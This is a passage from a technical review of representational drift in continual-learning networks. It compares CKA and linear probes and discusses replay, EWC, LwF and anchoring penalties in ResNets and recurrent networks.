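Two studies of the same benchmark show how much the choice of measure matters. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) split CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, into two tasks of five classes, each with its own readout. They trained networks on one task and then the other, without any method to prevent forgetting, and used CKA to compare each layer's response to first-task images before and after the second task. The responses barely changed in early layers but changed a lot in deep layers, so the researchers located the forgetting in the deep layers.

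Davari, Asadi and colleagues repeated the training but measured the loss with newly trained linear probes. The table shows their ResNet results, as percent accuracy on the first task, next to the CKA scores they took from the earlier paper.

| Block | Probe before task 2 | Probe after task 2 | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | 63.54 | 64.62 | +1.08 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.24 | 69.50 | +1.26 | 0.93 |
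| 2 | 71.62 | 71.34 | −0.28 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.64 | 76.52 | −1.12 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.06 | 78.98 | −1.08 | 0.31 |
| 5 (deepest) | 85.82 | 80.10 | −5.72 | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, but a newly trained probe on the last block lost less than 6 points. CKA and the probe disagreed most clearly at block 4, where CKA fell to 0.31 while the probe lost about 1 point. In the first four blocks of a VGG network, which has no skip connections, the probe lost 1.08, 1.08, 2.90 and 6.06 points, and CKA fell from 0.95 to 0.66.

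The measures disagree because a newly trained probe, like a readout that is updated as the code changes, can undo any invertible linear change, whereas CKA falls unless the change only rotates, reflects or rescales the representation. CKA also does not distinguish improvement from damage. It was below 1 in the first two ResNet blocks, where the probes became slightly better.

The studies found most of the change in the same part of the network but addressed different questions about it. Ramasesh and colleagues also reset layers to their weights from before the second task. Resetting the deepest layers restored much of the lost accuracy, whereas resetting the same number of early layers restored far less. Changes in the deep layers therefore caused the wrong answers. Most of the information survived these changes, but the old readout could no longer use it.

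An experiment in the appendix of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* points the same way. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a linear model on the internal activations of networks that had forgotten the first task:

| First-task accuracy | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before task 2 | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After task 2 | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear model on activations after task 2 | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
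| Linear model on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The last row is a necessary control, because a linear classifier can do fairly well on a large number of random features. This linear model drew on activations from many layers at once, and after forgetting it relied more on the early ones. Its recovery is thus compatible with real damage to the last layer. The ResNet's starting accuracy also differs by about 8 points between the two papers, so their numbers support a comparison of patterns and little more. (Both papers print the CKA formula with the norms in the denominator squared. That version would not give 1 for identical codes, and must be a misprint.)

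Longer task sequences cause larger losses even when accuracy is measured with a fresh probe. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, Davari, Asadi and colleagues found that naive training reduced first-task accuracy from 82.2% to 20.8% with the network's own readout, while a fresh probe trained at the end reached 64.8%. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) ended at 36.2% with its own readout and 70.1% with a fresh probe, and replay with 20 stored images per class ended at 61.3% and 76.0%. Replay's lead over naive training was about 40 points with the network's own readout and about 11 with a fresh probe, so much of its advantage in this experiment came from keeping the readout matched to the representation.

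Ramasesh and colleagues found that stronger replay and stronger elastic weight consolidation (EWC) both raised CKA in the deep layers, and concluded that the two methods work by stabilizing those layers. Si and Qin's finding of drift under replay is consistent with this, because replay can reduce change relative to naive training without stopping it, and CKA would not detect any rotation that remained.

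### How reliable CKA is

CKA can be far too high when a layer has many units and the probe set is small. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA approaches 1 even for independent random matrices as the number of units grows. For two random codes with $p$ units each and $n$ inputs, the approximation they give reduces to

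$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

With 512 units and 500 inputs, random codes get a standard CKA score of 0.51. Si and Qin use this standard score on whole stages of a ResNet-18. The last stage has 25,088 activations per image, and random codes of that size would score 0.98 with 500 inputs. The inflation should be much smaller for real activations, because they are strongly correlated. It also cannot explain all of their results, because CKA was lowest in the first stage, which has eight times as many activations as the last. But the high scores in later stages would be more convincing with a correction.

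One correction is debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's comparison with itself. Murphy and colleagues found that it gave scores near zero for random data and for brain recordings shuffled relative to the images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs of one representation many times, recompute the score each time, and set the zero point near the top of the resulting scores. They also show that taking the best match over many layer pairs inflates scores further, and correct for this by shuffling before selecting the match. After calibration, most of the apparent convergence between different large models disappeared on global measures such as CKA, but not on measures of which inputs are nearest neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that this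 contrast may depend on calibrating a maximum over layers. Drift studies can avoid that dispute by comparing each layer only with itself at different times.

No correction removes the bias entirely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The squared distance between the same centered similarity matrices does have one, if each matrix is first divided by the number of units. The variance of their estimate is at most a constant times

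$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N_X} + \frac{1}{N_Y},$$

where CKD is the true distance, $M$ is the number of inputs, and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are the numbers of sampled units. The complexity of the inputs does not affect this rate, so natural images need not require enormous probe sets. Unlike CKA, however, the distance changes if all activations double.

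CKA can also be misleadingly low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took the last hidden representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved some of them in a direction that did not cross the class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the representation of a single image far enough had a similar effect. They also trained a network to minimize CKA between its layers while preserving its outputs, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. Conversely, CKA was high between the early layers of a trained network and those of an untrained one, although their filters were very different.

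Other changes can also affect the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that large, irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical codes lowers their CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that scaling or duplicating features, or adding redundant ones, changes how much each feature contributes to CKA, even though these operations can leave a ReLU network's function intact. A fall in CKA therefore shows that the geometry changed, but only a test of how the network uses the representation can show whether the change matters for the task. Davari, Horoi and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

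### Controls for a claim of drift

The first control is to measure accuracy on the old task at every checkpoint. A single measurement at the end could miss a period in which the network forgot the task and then relearned it from replay, possibly with a new internal representation. The similarity curve would then reflect forgetting and relearning as well as drift.

Naive training serves as a baseline because it does nothing to protect the old representations. A method whose similarity curve falls as fast as the naive one is not protecting them either, even if it preserves accuracy. A strongly penalized network is the opposite baseline, since it barely changes. Neither baseline shows why two methods differ, because methods also vary in how well they learn new tasks and how much their weights change. Si and Qin did not match their methods on these points, and describe their comparison as qualitative.

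Researchers also need to know how much the code varies within one checkpoint. Aitken and colleagues tested this in recordings from 73 mice that watched the same film clip ten times in each of three sessions. A linear classifier could identify which session a response came from with 68% accuracy. It performed at chance when separating the first and second halves of one session (51%) or its odd and even repeats (45%), so the difference between sessions was more than the variability within a session. An image classifier without random components has no such variability, because it produces identical activations each time it processes the same image. Si and Qin's recurrent network has random noise in its units, and running one checkpoint twice on the same trials would show how much the noise alone reduces similarity. The point at gap zero on their curves doesn't measure this, because it compares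 each vector with itself and is therefore always 1.

A claim about the direction of drift needs its own baseline. Deng and colleagues found that later movement favored directions that were already prominent while the network learned its second task. They compared how much of the movement these directions covered with how much 128 random sets of directions covered. The random sets had the same dimension and the same overlap with the directions that affect class scores.

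Finally, the network's normalization must not shift by itself. Batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers, subtracts a running mean from each channel and divides by a running standard deviation, both computed from recent training batches. If an old image produces a value of 3 in a channel whose running mean and standard deviation are both 1, the normalized value is 2. If training on new images raises both statistics to 2, the same image gives 0.5, even if no weight has changed. Group normalization avoids this by computing its statistics from each image separately, and Si and Qin use it for that reason. The ResNet that Ramasesh and colleagues tested has batch normalization, so shifting statistics may account for part of its low CKA. Their VGG network has no batch normalization, and its deep layers also changed most.

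## An image classifier trained on twenty tasks with four methods

Si and Qin's image experiment applies four training methods to the same network and the same sequence of tasks, and uses first-task images to measure how far the code moves under each. Si and Qin took the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and divided them into twenty tasks of five classes. For each method they trained ten networks with different random starting weights. The network is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with four stages of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. (A channel is the output of one filter across all positions in the image.)

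Training on each task lasts at most 60 passes through the data and stops earlier if the loss on validation images has not fallen for ten passes. The weights from the best pass become the checkpoint. At the start of the next task, the learning rate, which sets the step size, returns to 0.2 and declines again. These restarts could change the weights even if the next task contained nothing new, and the experiment has no control that separates their effect from that of new classes.

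The networks start from random weights, so the first checkpoint holds features learned from only five classes. Some of the later change may therefore be the ordinary development of a network early in training. The curves of similarity against task gap average early and late pairs of checkpoints together, so they would not reveal whether the representations changed quickly over the first five tasks and slowly afterward.

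### Accuracy and change under each method

The table summarizes the results. Si and Qin present the accuracies as color-coded matrices and describe the differences in words. Guessing randomly among a task's five classes would give 20% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on earlier tasks | Learning of new tasks | First-task code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Falls rapidly | Good | Changes while the task is forgotten |
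| EWC | Kept, for what the network learned | Poor | Almost frozen |
| LwF | Better than naive, below replay | Good | Moves gradually, at an intermediate rate |
| Replay | Highest overall | Good | Moves steadily with each further task |

This ordering fits the predictions of van der Veldt and colleagues. Under naive training, the network was accurate mainly on the task it had just learned.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept the code almost still, but the networks adapted poorly to later tasks. One reason is that the separate penalties for earlier tasks add up. For a single weight, the penalties before task $t$ combine into

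$$\sum_{q<t} F_q(\theta-\theta_q^*)^2 = \Big(\sum_{q<t} F_q\Big)(\theta-\bar\theta)^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the weight's old values, each counted in proportion to its importance $F_q$. If a weight matters equally to every task, the penalty holds it 19 times as tightly during task 20 as during task 2.

A nearly frozen network can score well on a common measure of forgetting. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) defines forgetting as a network's best earlier accuracy on a task minus its current accuracy. A network that reaches 30% on a new task and stays there has a forgetting score of zero, although it has learned very little. Si and Qin therefore track new-task learning separately and treat EWC as an example of a nearly frozen network instead of a fair competitor to replay.

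Si and Qin test only one penalty strength on ImageNet, $\lambda = 5\times10^5$. The effect of this value depends on how they compute the importances. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several common methods. The exact method squares the gradient for each example and then averages, while popular software libraries combine the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. If two examples give gradients of 3 and −3, the first method gives an importance of 9 and the second gives 0. On a simple digit benchmark, EWC needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger with the batch method than with the exact one. Si and Qin say only that they estimate the importances from each task's training data, so the frozen code and the poor learning show how strong their penalty was better than the value of $\lambda$ does.

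EWC does not always behave this way. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes, van de Ven found that EWC with a well-chosen $\lambda$ raised average final accuracy from 70% to 83–85%, depending on how he computed the importances. Those networks must have learned the later tasks reasonably well, since the average includes them. Five tasks are far fewer than twenty, but the result suggests that a weaker penalty might have given Si and Qin a network that learned new tasks and remembered old ones. We don't know how much that network's code would have drifted. Given the effect of EWC's strength that Ramasesh and colleagues found, results from a single setting don't show how EWC behaves at other strengths.

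Learning without Forgetting (LwF) fell between the extremes. Si and Qin's version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the outputs have moved from the old ones. The divergence is zero when the old and new probabilities agree and grows as they separate. In the loss, it is multiplied by $\lambda_d\kappa^2 = 120$, where $\lambda_d = 30$ is the distillation weight and $\kappa = 2$ is the softening temperature.

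LwF retained old tasks less well than replay, perhaps because it constrains the old outputs only on new-task images. Some of the change in representations under LwF accompanied a loss of accuracy, so not all of it can be called drift. The intermediate curve combines drift and forgetting, and a similarity score cannot separate the two.

Drift is clearest in the networks trained with replay. They learned new tasks throughout the sequence and kept high accuracy on the old ones, but the similarity between checkpoints declined smoothly as more tasks separated them. The correlation between an image's old and new activations fell in every stage that Si and Qin measured.

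The replay buffer was unusually large. It held 300 images per class, about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 training images ImageNet has for each class. During the last task, the buffer holds 28,500 images from 95 earlier classes, nearly five times as many images as the new task provides. *Balanced Destruction-Reconstruction Dynamics for Memory-replay Class Incremental Learning* (2023) uses a memory of 2,000 images for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, or 20 per class once the network has seen every class. Chaudhry and colleagues, whom Si and Qin cite for their replay method, stored between one and thirteen images per class.

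Even such small buffers help considerably. On CIFAR-100 split into tasks of five classes, Chaudhry and colleagues found that replay beat methods without a memory by 15 percentage points with one stored image per class and by about 28 points with thirteen. Each network saw the new data only once, and accuracy was still rising with buffer size at thirteen images per class. A smaller buffer in Si and Qin's experiment would probably have let the representations change more, as Ramasesh and colleagues found. It would probably also have lowered accuracy on old tasks, in which case some of the extra change would not have counted as drift.

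Replay also differs from the other methods in what the network has to learn. Its loss covers every class seen so far, so the network must learn to tell a bird in the current task from one in an earlier task. The LwF loss on new images compares only the five current classes. Learning to separate similar classes from different tasks may change the old classes' representations, even though the task-incremental test does not require this separation. Some of the drift under replay could therefore come from the harder training problem rather than from how freely replay lets the weights change.

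The curves cannot isolate the effect of the constraint because Si and Qin did not match the methods for retention, new-task learning or the distance their weights traveled. The EWC networks, for instance, learned little after the first tasks, and learning little requires less change to a network's code. Matching the distance would also require care, because Si and Qin's network standardizes each filter's weights to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before using them. Doubling all the weights in a filter therefore leaves its output essentially unchanged, so two networks could be far apart in raw weights and still compute nearly the same activations.

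The experiment also used only one task order. In ImageNet's usual numbering, the first 100 classes are all animals, and neighboring classes are often closely related. If Si and Qin's version of the dataset keeps that numbering, successive tasks are more alike than randomly chosen ones would be. This could affect the amount of change, because Ramasesh and colleagues found the most forgetting when two tasks were moderately similar, and less when they were very similar or very different.

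Early tasks can also influence where the code moves later. Deng and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared a first task, learned different second tasks, and then received identical training data. In all four architectures and on both datasets, each network's code later moved more along the directions made prominent by its own second task than along those made prominent by its partner's. Training from ten random initializations under one task order cannot reveal such an effect.

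### What stayed in place under replay

Under replay, the codes of individual first-task images moved faster in later stages than in earlier ones. Si and Qin attribute this to later stages holding more task-specific features. But a later stage also receives changed activations from the earlier stages, so its codes can move even if its own weights stay fixed. Passing the old stage-3 activations through the new stage 4 would show how much of the movement in stage 4 comes from changes to its own weights.

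The arrangement of the classes changed much less. To visualize it, Si and Qin reduced the stage-4 activations from all checkpoints to 512 dimensions, which kept 70–90% of their variance, and then to two with UMAP, a nonlinear method for plotting high-dimensional data. They fitted one map to all the checkpoints together, so positions in the plots are comparable. Under replay, images of the same first-task class stayed clustered, although the clusters moved and changed shape. The clusters held together less well under LwF. UMAP can distort distances, and Si and Qin use it only as an illustration.

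In stages 2 to 4, centered kernel alignment (CKA) was 0.87–0.97 between adjacent checkpoints and about 0.68–0.80 between the first and last checkpoints, which were nineteen tasks apart. Correlations between the same image's activation vectors at different checkpoints fell substantially more than CKA over the same gaps. Among these three stages, the deeper ones had lower CKA.

The scores do not show which relations among the images survived. Suppose the centered similarity matrix at checkpoint $i$ is $B + E_i$, where $B$ reflects which images belong to the same class and $E_i$ reflects the finer relations among individual images. If $B$ stays the same while $E_i$ changes to an unrelated matrix of equal size, and neither overlaps with $B$, then

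$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|B\|_F^2}{\|B\|_F^2 + \|E\|_F^2}.$$

A score of 0.7 could therefore arise even if all the finer relations had changed, as long as class membership accounted for 70% of the matrix's squared size. Some stable class structure is almost guaranteed, because the first-task images come from only five classes, which the network still separates correctly.

A shuffling test could distinguish the two possibilities. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain recordings and found that standard CKA changed little when they shuffled which recording belonged to which image. Si and Qin could shuffle the images within each class at one checkpoint and recompute the score. If it stayed near 0.7, the network would have preserved mostly the division into classes. If it fell sharply, the network would also have preserved relations among individual images.

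Stage 1 does not fit the pattern. Its CKA between adjacent checkpoints was only about 0.64 and varied widely among the ten networks, although early stages changed more slowly in the direct comparison of activations. Ramasesh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their CKA scores, though after only one further task.

Si and Qin do not explain the low score, but a large component shared by all images could produce it. Suppose four images give the activations $(10,2)$, $(10,2)$, $(10,0)$ and $(10,0)$, and at the next checkpoint $(10,2)$, $(10,0)$, $(10,2)$ and $(10,0)$. The average cosine similarity between an image's old and new activations is 0.99, because the first unit dominates. CKA is 0, because centering removes the first unit's contribution, which is the same for every image, and the second unit now groups the images differently. Early filters respond to simple patterns that occur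 in most photographs, so stage 1 may have a large shared component.

Some of the movement in stage 4 may not reach the readout. Si and Qin measure the full activation array, which has a value for every channel at each of 49 positions. A standard ResNet-18 averages each channel over its positions before the readout. If a channel's activity moves from the left of the image to the right, the measured code changes but the readout's input stays the same, so the readout doesn't need to adjust. Repeating the measurement after the averaging step would show how much drift remains in the code that the readout uses.

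### Anchoring the first-task code

Comparing four methods can show only that drift and new learning tend to go together. To change drift while keeping the method fixed, Si and Qin added a penalty to replay that holds the first-task code near its original values. After the first task they save the activations $r_1^\ell(x)$ of a fixed set of first-task images in stages 3 and 4. On all later tasks they minimize

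$$\mathcal{L}_{anchor}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{replay}(\theta) + \lambda_a \left\langle \frac{\|r_\theta^\ell(x) - r_1^\ell(x)\|^2}{\langle\|r_1^\ell\|^2\rangle} \right\rangle_{x,\;\ell\in\{3,4\}},$$

where $r_\theta^\ell(x)$ is the current activation vector and the angle brackets denote averages. For each stage, the penalty is the normalized distance between the current and original codes. The anchor strength $\lambda_a$ sets how much a given displacement costs, and $\lambda_a = 0$ gives ordinary replay. Unlike EWC, this penalty lets the weights move freely as long as the activations for the anchored images stay where they were.

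Si and Qin measured final drift, task-1 accuracy and forward accuracy at each anchor strength. Final drift is one minus the average cosine similarity between the first and last codes. Task-1 accuracy is the accuracy on the first task at the last checkpoint. Forward accuracy is the best validation accuracy the network reaches on each new task while training on it, averaged over tasks, so later forgetting does not affect it.

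As the anchor became stronger, final drift fell and task-1 accuracy held steady, but forward accuracy declined, so the networks that drifted more also learned new tasks better. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the comparison between EWC and replay, because only the penalty varies while the buffer, architecture and replay loss stay the same. It shows that suppressing drift in this way makes the network worse at learning new tasks, but not that drift itself helps a network learn.

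The anchor strength affects both quantities, so they would rise and fall together even if neither influenced the other. A very small learning rate would do much the same, since the code would barely move and the network would learn little. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the changes in the old and new images' codes are approximately

$$\Delta r_{old} \approx J_{old}\,\Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta r_{new} \approx J_{new}\,\Delta\theta,$$

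where the matrices $J_{old}$ and $J_{new}$ describe how each set of codes responds to the weights. The anchor discourages every weight change that makes $\Delta r_{old}$ large. Old and new images pass through the same filters, so many of these changes are also useful for the new task. Blocking them slows learning even if the movement of the old code has no benefit of its own.

Si and Qin share this reservation, noting that the penalty changes the optimization problem and may remove useful freedom for reasons unrelated to drift, and that another form of anchoring might suppress drift with less harm. Their result is equally consistent with drift supporting later learning and with drift being an unavoidable side effect of the weight changes that learning requires. To separate these explanations, they propose experiments that vary drift while matching retention, new-task performance and how far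 the weights move.

The penalty also restricts more than the drift it is meant to control. It restricts changes in scale, which the cosine-based drift score ignores, and it restricts movement in the readout's null space as strongly as movement that would worsen answers on the old tasks. A better comparison would keep performance on the old tasks equally stable and vary only which of these movements the penalty blocks.

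Si and Qin use the same symbol for the anchored images and for the probe set that measures drift, which suggests that the two sets are identical. If so, training holds in place the representations of the same images later used to measure drift, and the representations of other first-task images may have drifted more than the score indicates.

Deng and colleagues tested whether how much a penalty harms performance depends only on how much movement it removes. They trained networks on a final task with replay and penalized the movement of old codes within a small set of 8 to 24 directions. One version penalized the directions in which the code had moved most while the networks learned their second task. Another penalized random directions, chosen to contain the same amount of movement during normal training. They then adjusted the penalty on the random directions until it removed about as much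 movement as the first penalty.

Blocking the early directions slowed new learning more than blocking the random ones. This is what one would expect if a penalty does harm by blocking the particular changes that the new task needs. If the amount of drift determined how well a network learns, the two penalties should have slowed learning about equally. The effects on old-task accuracy were less consistent. These networks started from pretrained weights, and the measure of new learning was average accuracy over the first five passes through the data, so the results mainly reflect how quickly a network learns rather than how well it could eventually perform.

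## Recurrent networks trained on digit and cognitive tasks

At each time step, a recurrent network combines new input with its own previous activity:

$$h_{s+1} = \phi(W_{rec}h_s + W_{in}x_s), \qquad y_s = W_{out}h_s,$$

where $x_s$ is the input at step $s$, $h_s$ the hidden activity, $y_s$ the output and $\phi$ a nonlinear function. The representation of a trial is the whole path $h_1, \dots, h_S$, and the same weights generate every step of it. Keeping an old task intact therefore means keeping a usable path, which is harder than keeping a usable point.

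### How a small change grows over a trial

Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues (2020), in *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning*, point out that small changes in individual weights can have large effects on the hidden state as a trial goes on. Suppose a linear unit stores a value by feeding it back to itself with a weight of 1. If training on a new task lowers that weight to 0.99, only 37% of the value is left after 100 steps. The same change has much less effect on a unit that doesn't have to store anything. With a feedback weight of 0.5 and a constant input of 1, such a unit settles at 2, and lowering the weight to 0.49 moves it only to 1.96.

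Feedback also reduces the number of harmless directions. A change $\delta$ in the readout's null space does not affect the current output, but the recurrent weights may carry it into directions that the readout uses. In a linear network, $\delta$ changes the output $k$ steps later by $W_{out}W_{rec}^k\,\delta$, so it is harmless only if this is zero for every $k$. For example, if the readout uses only unit 1, and unit 1 copies unit 2 from the previous step, a disturbance in unit 2 does not change the current output but changes the next one.

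The hidden code can still change completely without affecting the output, but more weights have to change together. In a linear network that starts each trial at zero, the replacement

$$W_{rec} \to QW_{rec}Q^{-1}, \qquad W_{in} \to QW_{in}, \qquad W_{out} \to W_{out}Q^{-1}$$

turns every $h_s$ into $Qh_s$ and keeps every output. With a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately, reordering the units still works exactly.

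In *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020) found that the amount a network has to remember matters more than how long it runs, contrary to what the toy unit suggests. They trained networks of 256 units to repeat a random binary pattern after a stop signal. In one version the pattern grew with the input, and in another it stayed at five steps while blank steps made the input longer. The average importance that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) assigns to recurrent weights rose quickly with the length of the pattern but not with the number of blank steps. When many weights become important, a penalty on changing them leaves little room for the next task. Longer trials need not cause errors to accumulate as they do in the linear toy unit, because a nonlinear network can hold a memory in a state that it returns to after a small disturbance.

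### Digits drawn stroke by stroke

The earliest of these measurements come from Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*. They used handwritten digits converted into pen strokes, and the network receives the stroke's direction at each time step. Each task is to tell two digits apart, such as 4 and 5. The ten digits make five tasks, swapping the horizontal and vertical coordinates gives another five, and reversing the sign of both coordinates gives five more. A network of only 30 recurrent units learned all fifteen tasks in sequence, with strong noise added to the inputs and the task identity provided at test time.

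Natural continual learning (NCL), the method that the paper introduces, combines a weight penalty with a restriction on the direction of updates. Let $\mu$ be the weights after the earlier tasks, and let the matrix $\Lambda$ describe how sensitive those tasks are to each direction of weight change. With $\gamma$ as the step size and $\ell_k$ as the loss on task $k$, gradient descent on an ordinary weight penalty and the NCL update are

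$$\text{penalty:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\big[\nabla\ell_k + \Lambda(\theta-\mu)\big],$$
$$\text{NCL:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\big[\Lambda^{-1}\nabla\ell_k + (\theta-\mu)\big].$$

The second bracket is the first multiplied by $\Lambda^{-1}$, so both updates stop at the same weight settings but take different paths there. If $\Lambda$ is 100 in some direction, NCL follows the new task's gradient in that direction at a hundredth of the usual speed, so the network avoids damaging the old task as its weights change. The path affected performance on the digit tasks, where a penalty method with the same objective and the same approximation of $\Lambda$, but a standard optimizer, ended with 24% errors at its default strength, far more than NCL.

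Kao and colleagues compared NCL with DOWM, their name for Duncker and colleagues' projection method, which blocks weight changes along directions occupied by activity from old tasks. They also trained a network with replay. For two example tasks, they recorded the responses to 100 digits at several points in training and compared them with those recorded right after the network had learned the task. The table gives the similarity, $r^2$, across all units. The second task was 4 versus 5 and the third was 1 versus 7, so the earlier columns show activity from before the network had learned the task.

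| Method and task | 1 task learned | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCL, 4 vs 5 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| NCL, 1 vs 7 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DOWM, 4 vs 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DOWM, 1 vs 7 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Replay, 4 vs 5 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Replay, 1 vs 7 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

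Activity hardly changed under NCL and did not measurably change under DOWM. Under replay, it kept changing throughout training, though more slowly later on. The values from before learning are a useful baseline because the same digits can produce somewhat similar activity even in a network that cannot yet do the task. For 4 versus 5, replay's final score of 0.27 is closer to the pre-learning value of 0.13 than to 1, so by this measure the network had lost most of the code it had when it first learned the task.

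Whether this counts as drift depends on the accuracy of the replay network, which Kao and colleagues do not report next to these values. van der Veldt and colleagues read the result as a large change with performance maintained. That is a reasonable reading, given how much replay the network received. At every step it saw fresh examples from the real data of all earlier tasks, with no limited buffer, and updated its weights by

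$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{k}\nabla\ell_k + \frac{k-1}{k}\nabla\ell_{<k}\right],$$

where $\ell_{<k}$ is the average loss over the earlier tasks. The bracket equals the gradient of the average loss over all $k$ tasks, so the network was in effect training on everything it had met so far. A shortage of old examples cannot explain why the code moved.

Kao and colleagues' explanation is that weight-based methods favor the weights with which the network first solved a task, whereas replay allows any weight change that preserves the mapping from inputs to outputs. They expect other methods that constrain this mapping to allow the same changes. This explains why the code can change under replay, but not what causes it to change. The most obvious cause in this experiment is the gradient of each new task.

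The explanation fits NCL better than it fits DOWM, because DOWM limits the directions in which the weights can move from their current values but has no term that pulls them back to $\mu$. Yet DOWM's activity was the most stable.

DOWM's stability came with worse performance on later tasks. It still did well on the first task after training on all fifteen, but its activity separated the digits of later tasks less clearly. Kao and colleagues attribute this to DOWM overestimating how many directions the old tasks need. To test this, they ran NCL with DOWM's projection matrices in place of its own. Across 100 random task orders, this hybrid beat standard NCL on the first task, then fell further behind almost steadily on later tasks.

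NCL kept its old codes almost fixed and still had a lower average error over the fifteen tasks than the other projection methods. This is evidence against the idea that a network must let its old codes drift in order to keep learning, though only for fifteen small tasks. In Si and Qin's image experiment, however, the method that froze the code also learned new tasks badly. The digit tasks are much easier than sorting photographs, so the network may have had enough room for all of them. The paper also does not compare the accuracy of NCL and replay, so NCL may have given up some learning that replay would have allowed.

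The contrast is also relevant to brain data, where some studies find stable activity and others find drift. Kao and colleagues suggest that brains might protect some memories by stabilizing individual synapses and others by something like replay.

### Eighteen cognitive tasks

Si and Qin used a larger network and tasks modeled on animal experiments. In each trial, the network first holds fixation, then receives one or more stimuli from two rings of input units that represent directions, and after an optional delay responds on a ring of output units. Other input units indicate the task. In the Go tasks the network responds in the direction of the stimulus, and in the Anti tasks in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to compare the strengths of stimuli or judge whether two stimuli match. Si and Qin left out two of the twenty tasks in the standard collection because those two use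 only a few stimulus directions, so their training and test trials would have overlapped.

The network has 256 hidden units and 33 outputs. All eighteen tasks share these outputs, so the readout's null space has at least 223 dimensions no matter how many tasks the network learns. Changes in activity along some of these directions can still alter later outputs through the recurrent weights $W_{rec}$.

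For each task, Si and Qin generated 30,720 training trials and stored 300 for replay, or about 1%, compared with about a quarter in the image experiment. Replaying these trials kept almost all accuracies on learned tasks at 0.95 or above across checkpoints. The few exceptions were temporary, such as a drop on Go tasks just after the network started training on Anti tasks. Without replay, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance.

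The hidden activity changed throughout. Si and Qin followed trials from the first task, a Go task, and correlated the activity at different checkpoints. The table shows the correlations between checkpoints 17 tasks apart, the widest separation.

| What the vector holds | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average over the trial | about 0.63 |
| All units at all moments (the full trajectory) | 0.59 |
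| All units at one moment | between 0.43 and 0.59 |
| One unit's activity over time | about 0.43 |

Each value comes from a single pair of checkpoints in each of the ten networks. Because that pair includes the first checkpoint, some of the drop in similarity may reflect ordinary early development, as in the image experiment.

The two papers use different scales, so these correlations can't be compared directly with the lower replay scores for the digit tasks. If Kao and colleagues' $r^2$ is the square of an ordinary correlation, their final values of 0.27 and 0.36 correspond to correlations of 0.52 and 0.60. These are close to the 0.59 that Si and Qin found for the full trajectory, although the networks, tasks and kinds of replay differed.

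The order of the four values means that units kept their overall level of activity better than their timing. A unit that was highly active during first-task trials early in training tended to remain so, but it became active at different moments. The full trajectory scores nearly as high as the averages because it also includes the differences in level between units, so its score can be high even when timing has changed a lot. Suppose one unit's activity over three steps changes from $(9, 10, 11)$ to $(11, 10, 9)$ and another's from $(1, 2, 3)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. Both time courses have reversed, so their correlations are $-1$. The averages have not changed, and the full trajectories still correlate at 0.92, because the first unit is always much more active than the second.

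Si and Qin compared every moment of the trial at one checkpoint with every moment at another by correlating the population's activity. Under replay, the structure of the trial also remained recognizable. Activity during the response at one checkpoint resembled activity during the response at a later one, but not activity from unrelated parts of the trial. The resemblance weakened as the checkpoints grew further apart, and it was stronger during the stimulus and response than during fixation. Under naive training, activity at distant checkpoints showed almost no resemblance.

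Some of this structure comes from the inputs. At every checkpoint, the fixation signal switches off when the response begins, so the same parts of a trial should produce somewhat similar activity even if the recurrent computation has changed. The naively trained networks partly control for this, because they received the same inputs but lost most of the resemblance. The difference between fixation and the later periods could also reflect the task's demands. During fixation the network has to withhold a response, which many patterns of activity could achieve, whereas during the response period it has to output a particular direction.

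### Missing methods

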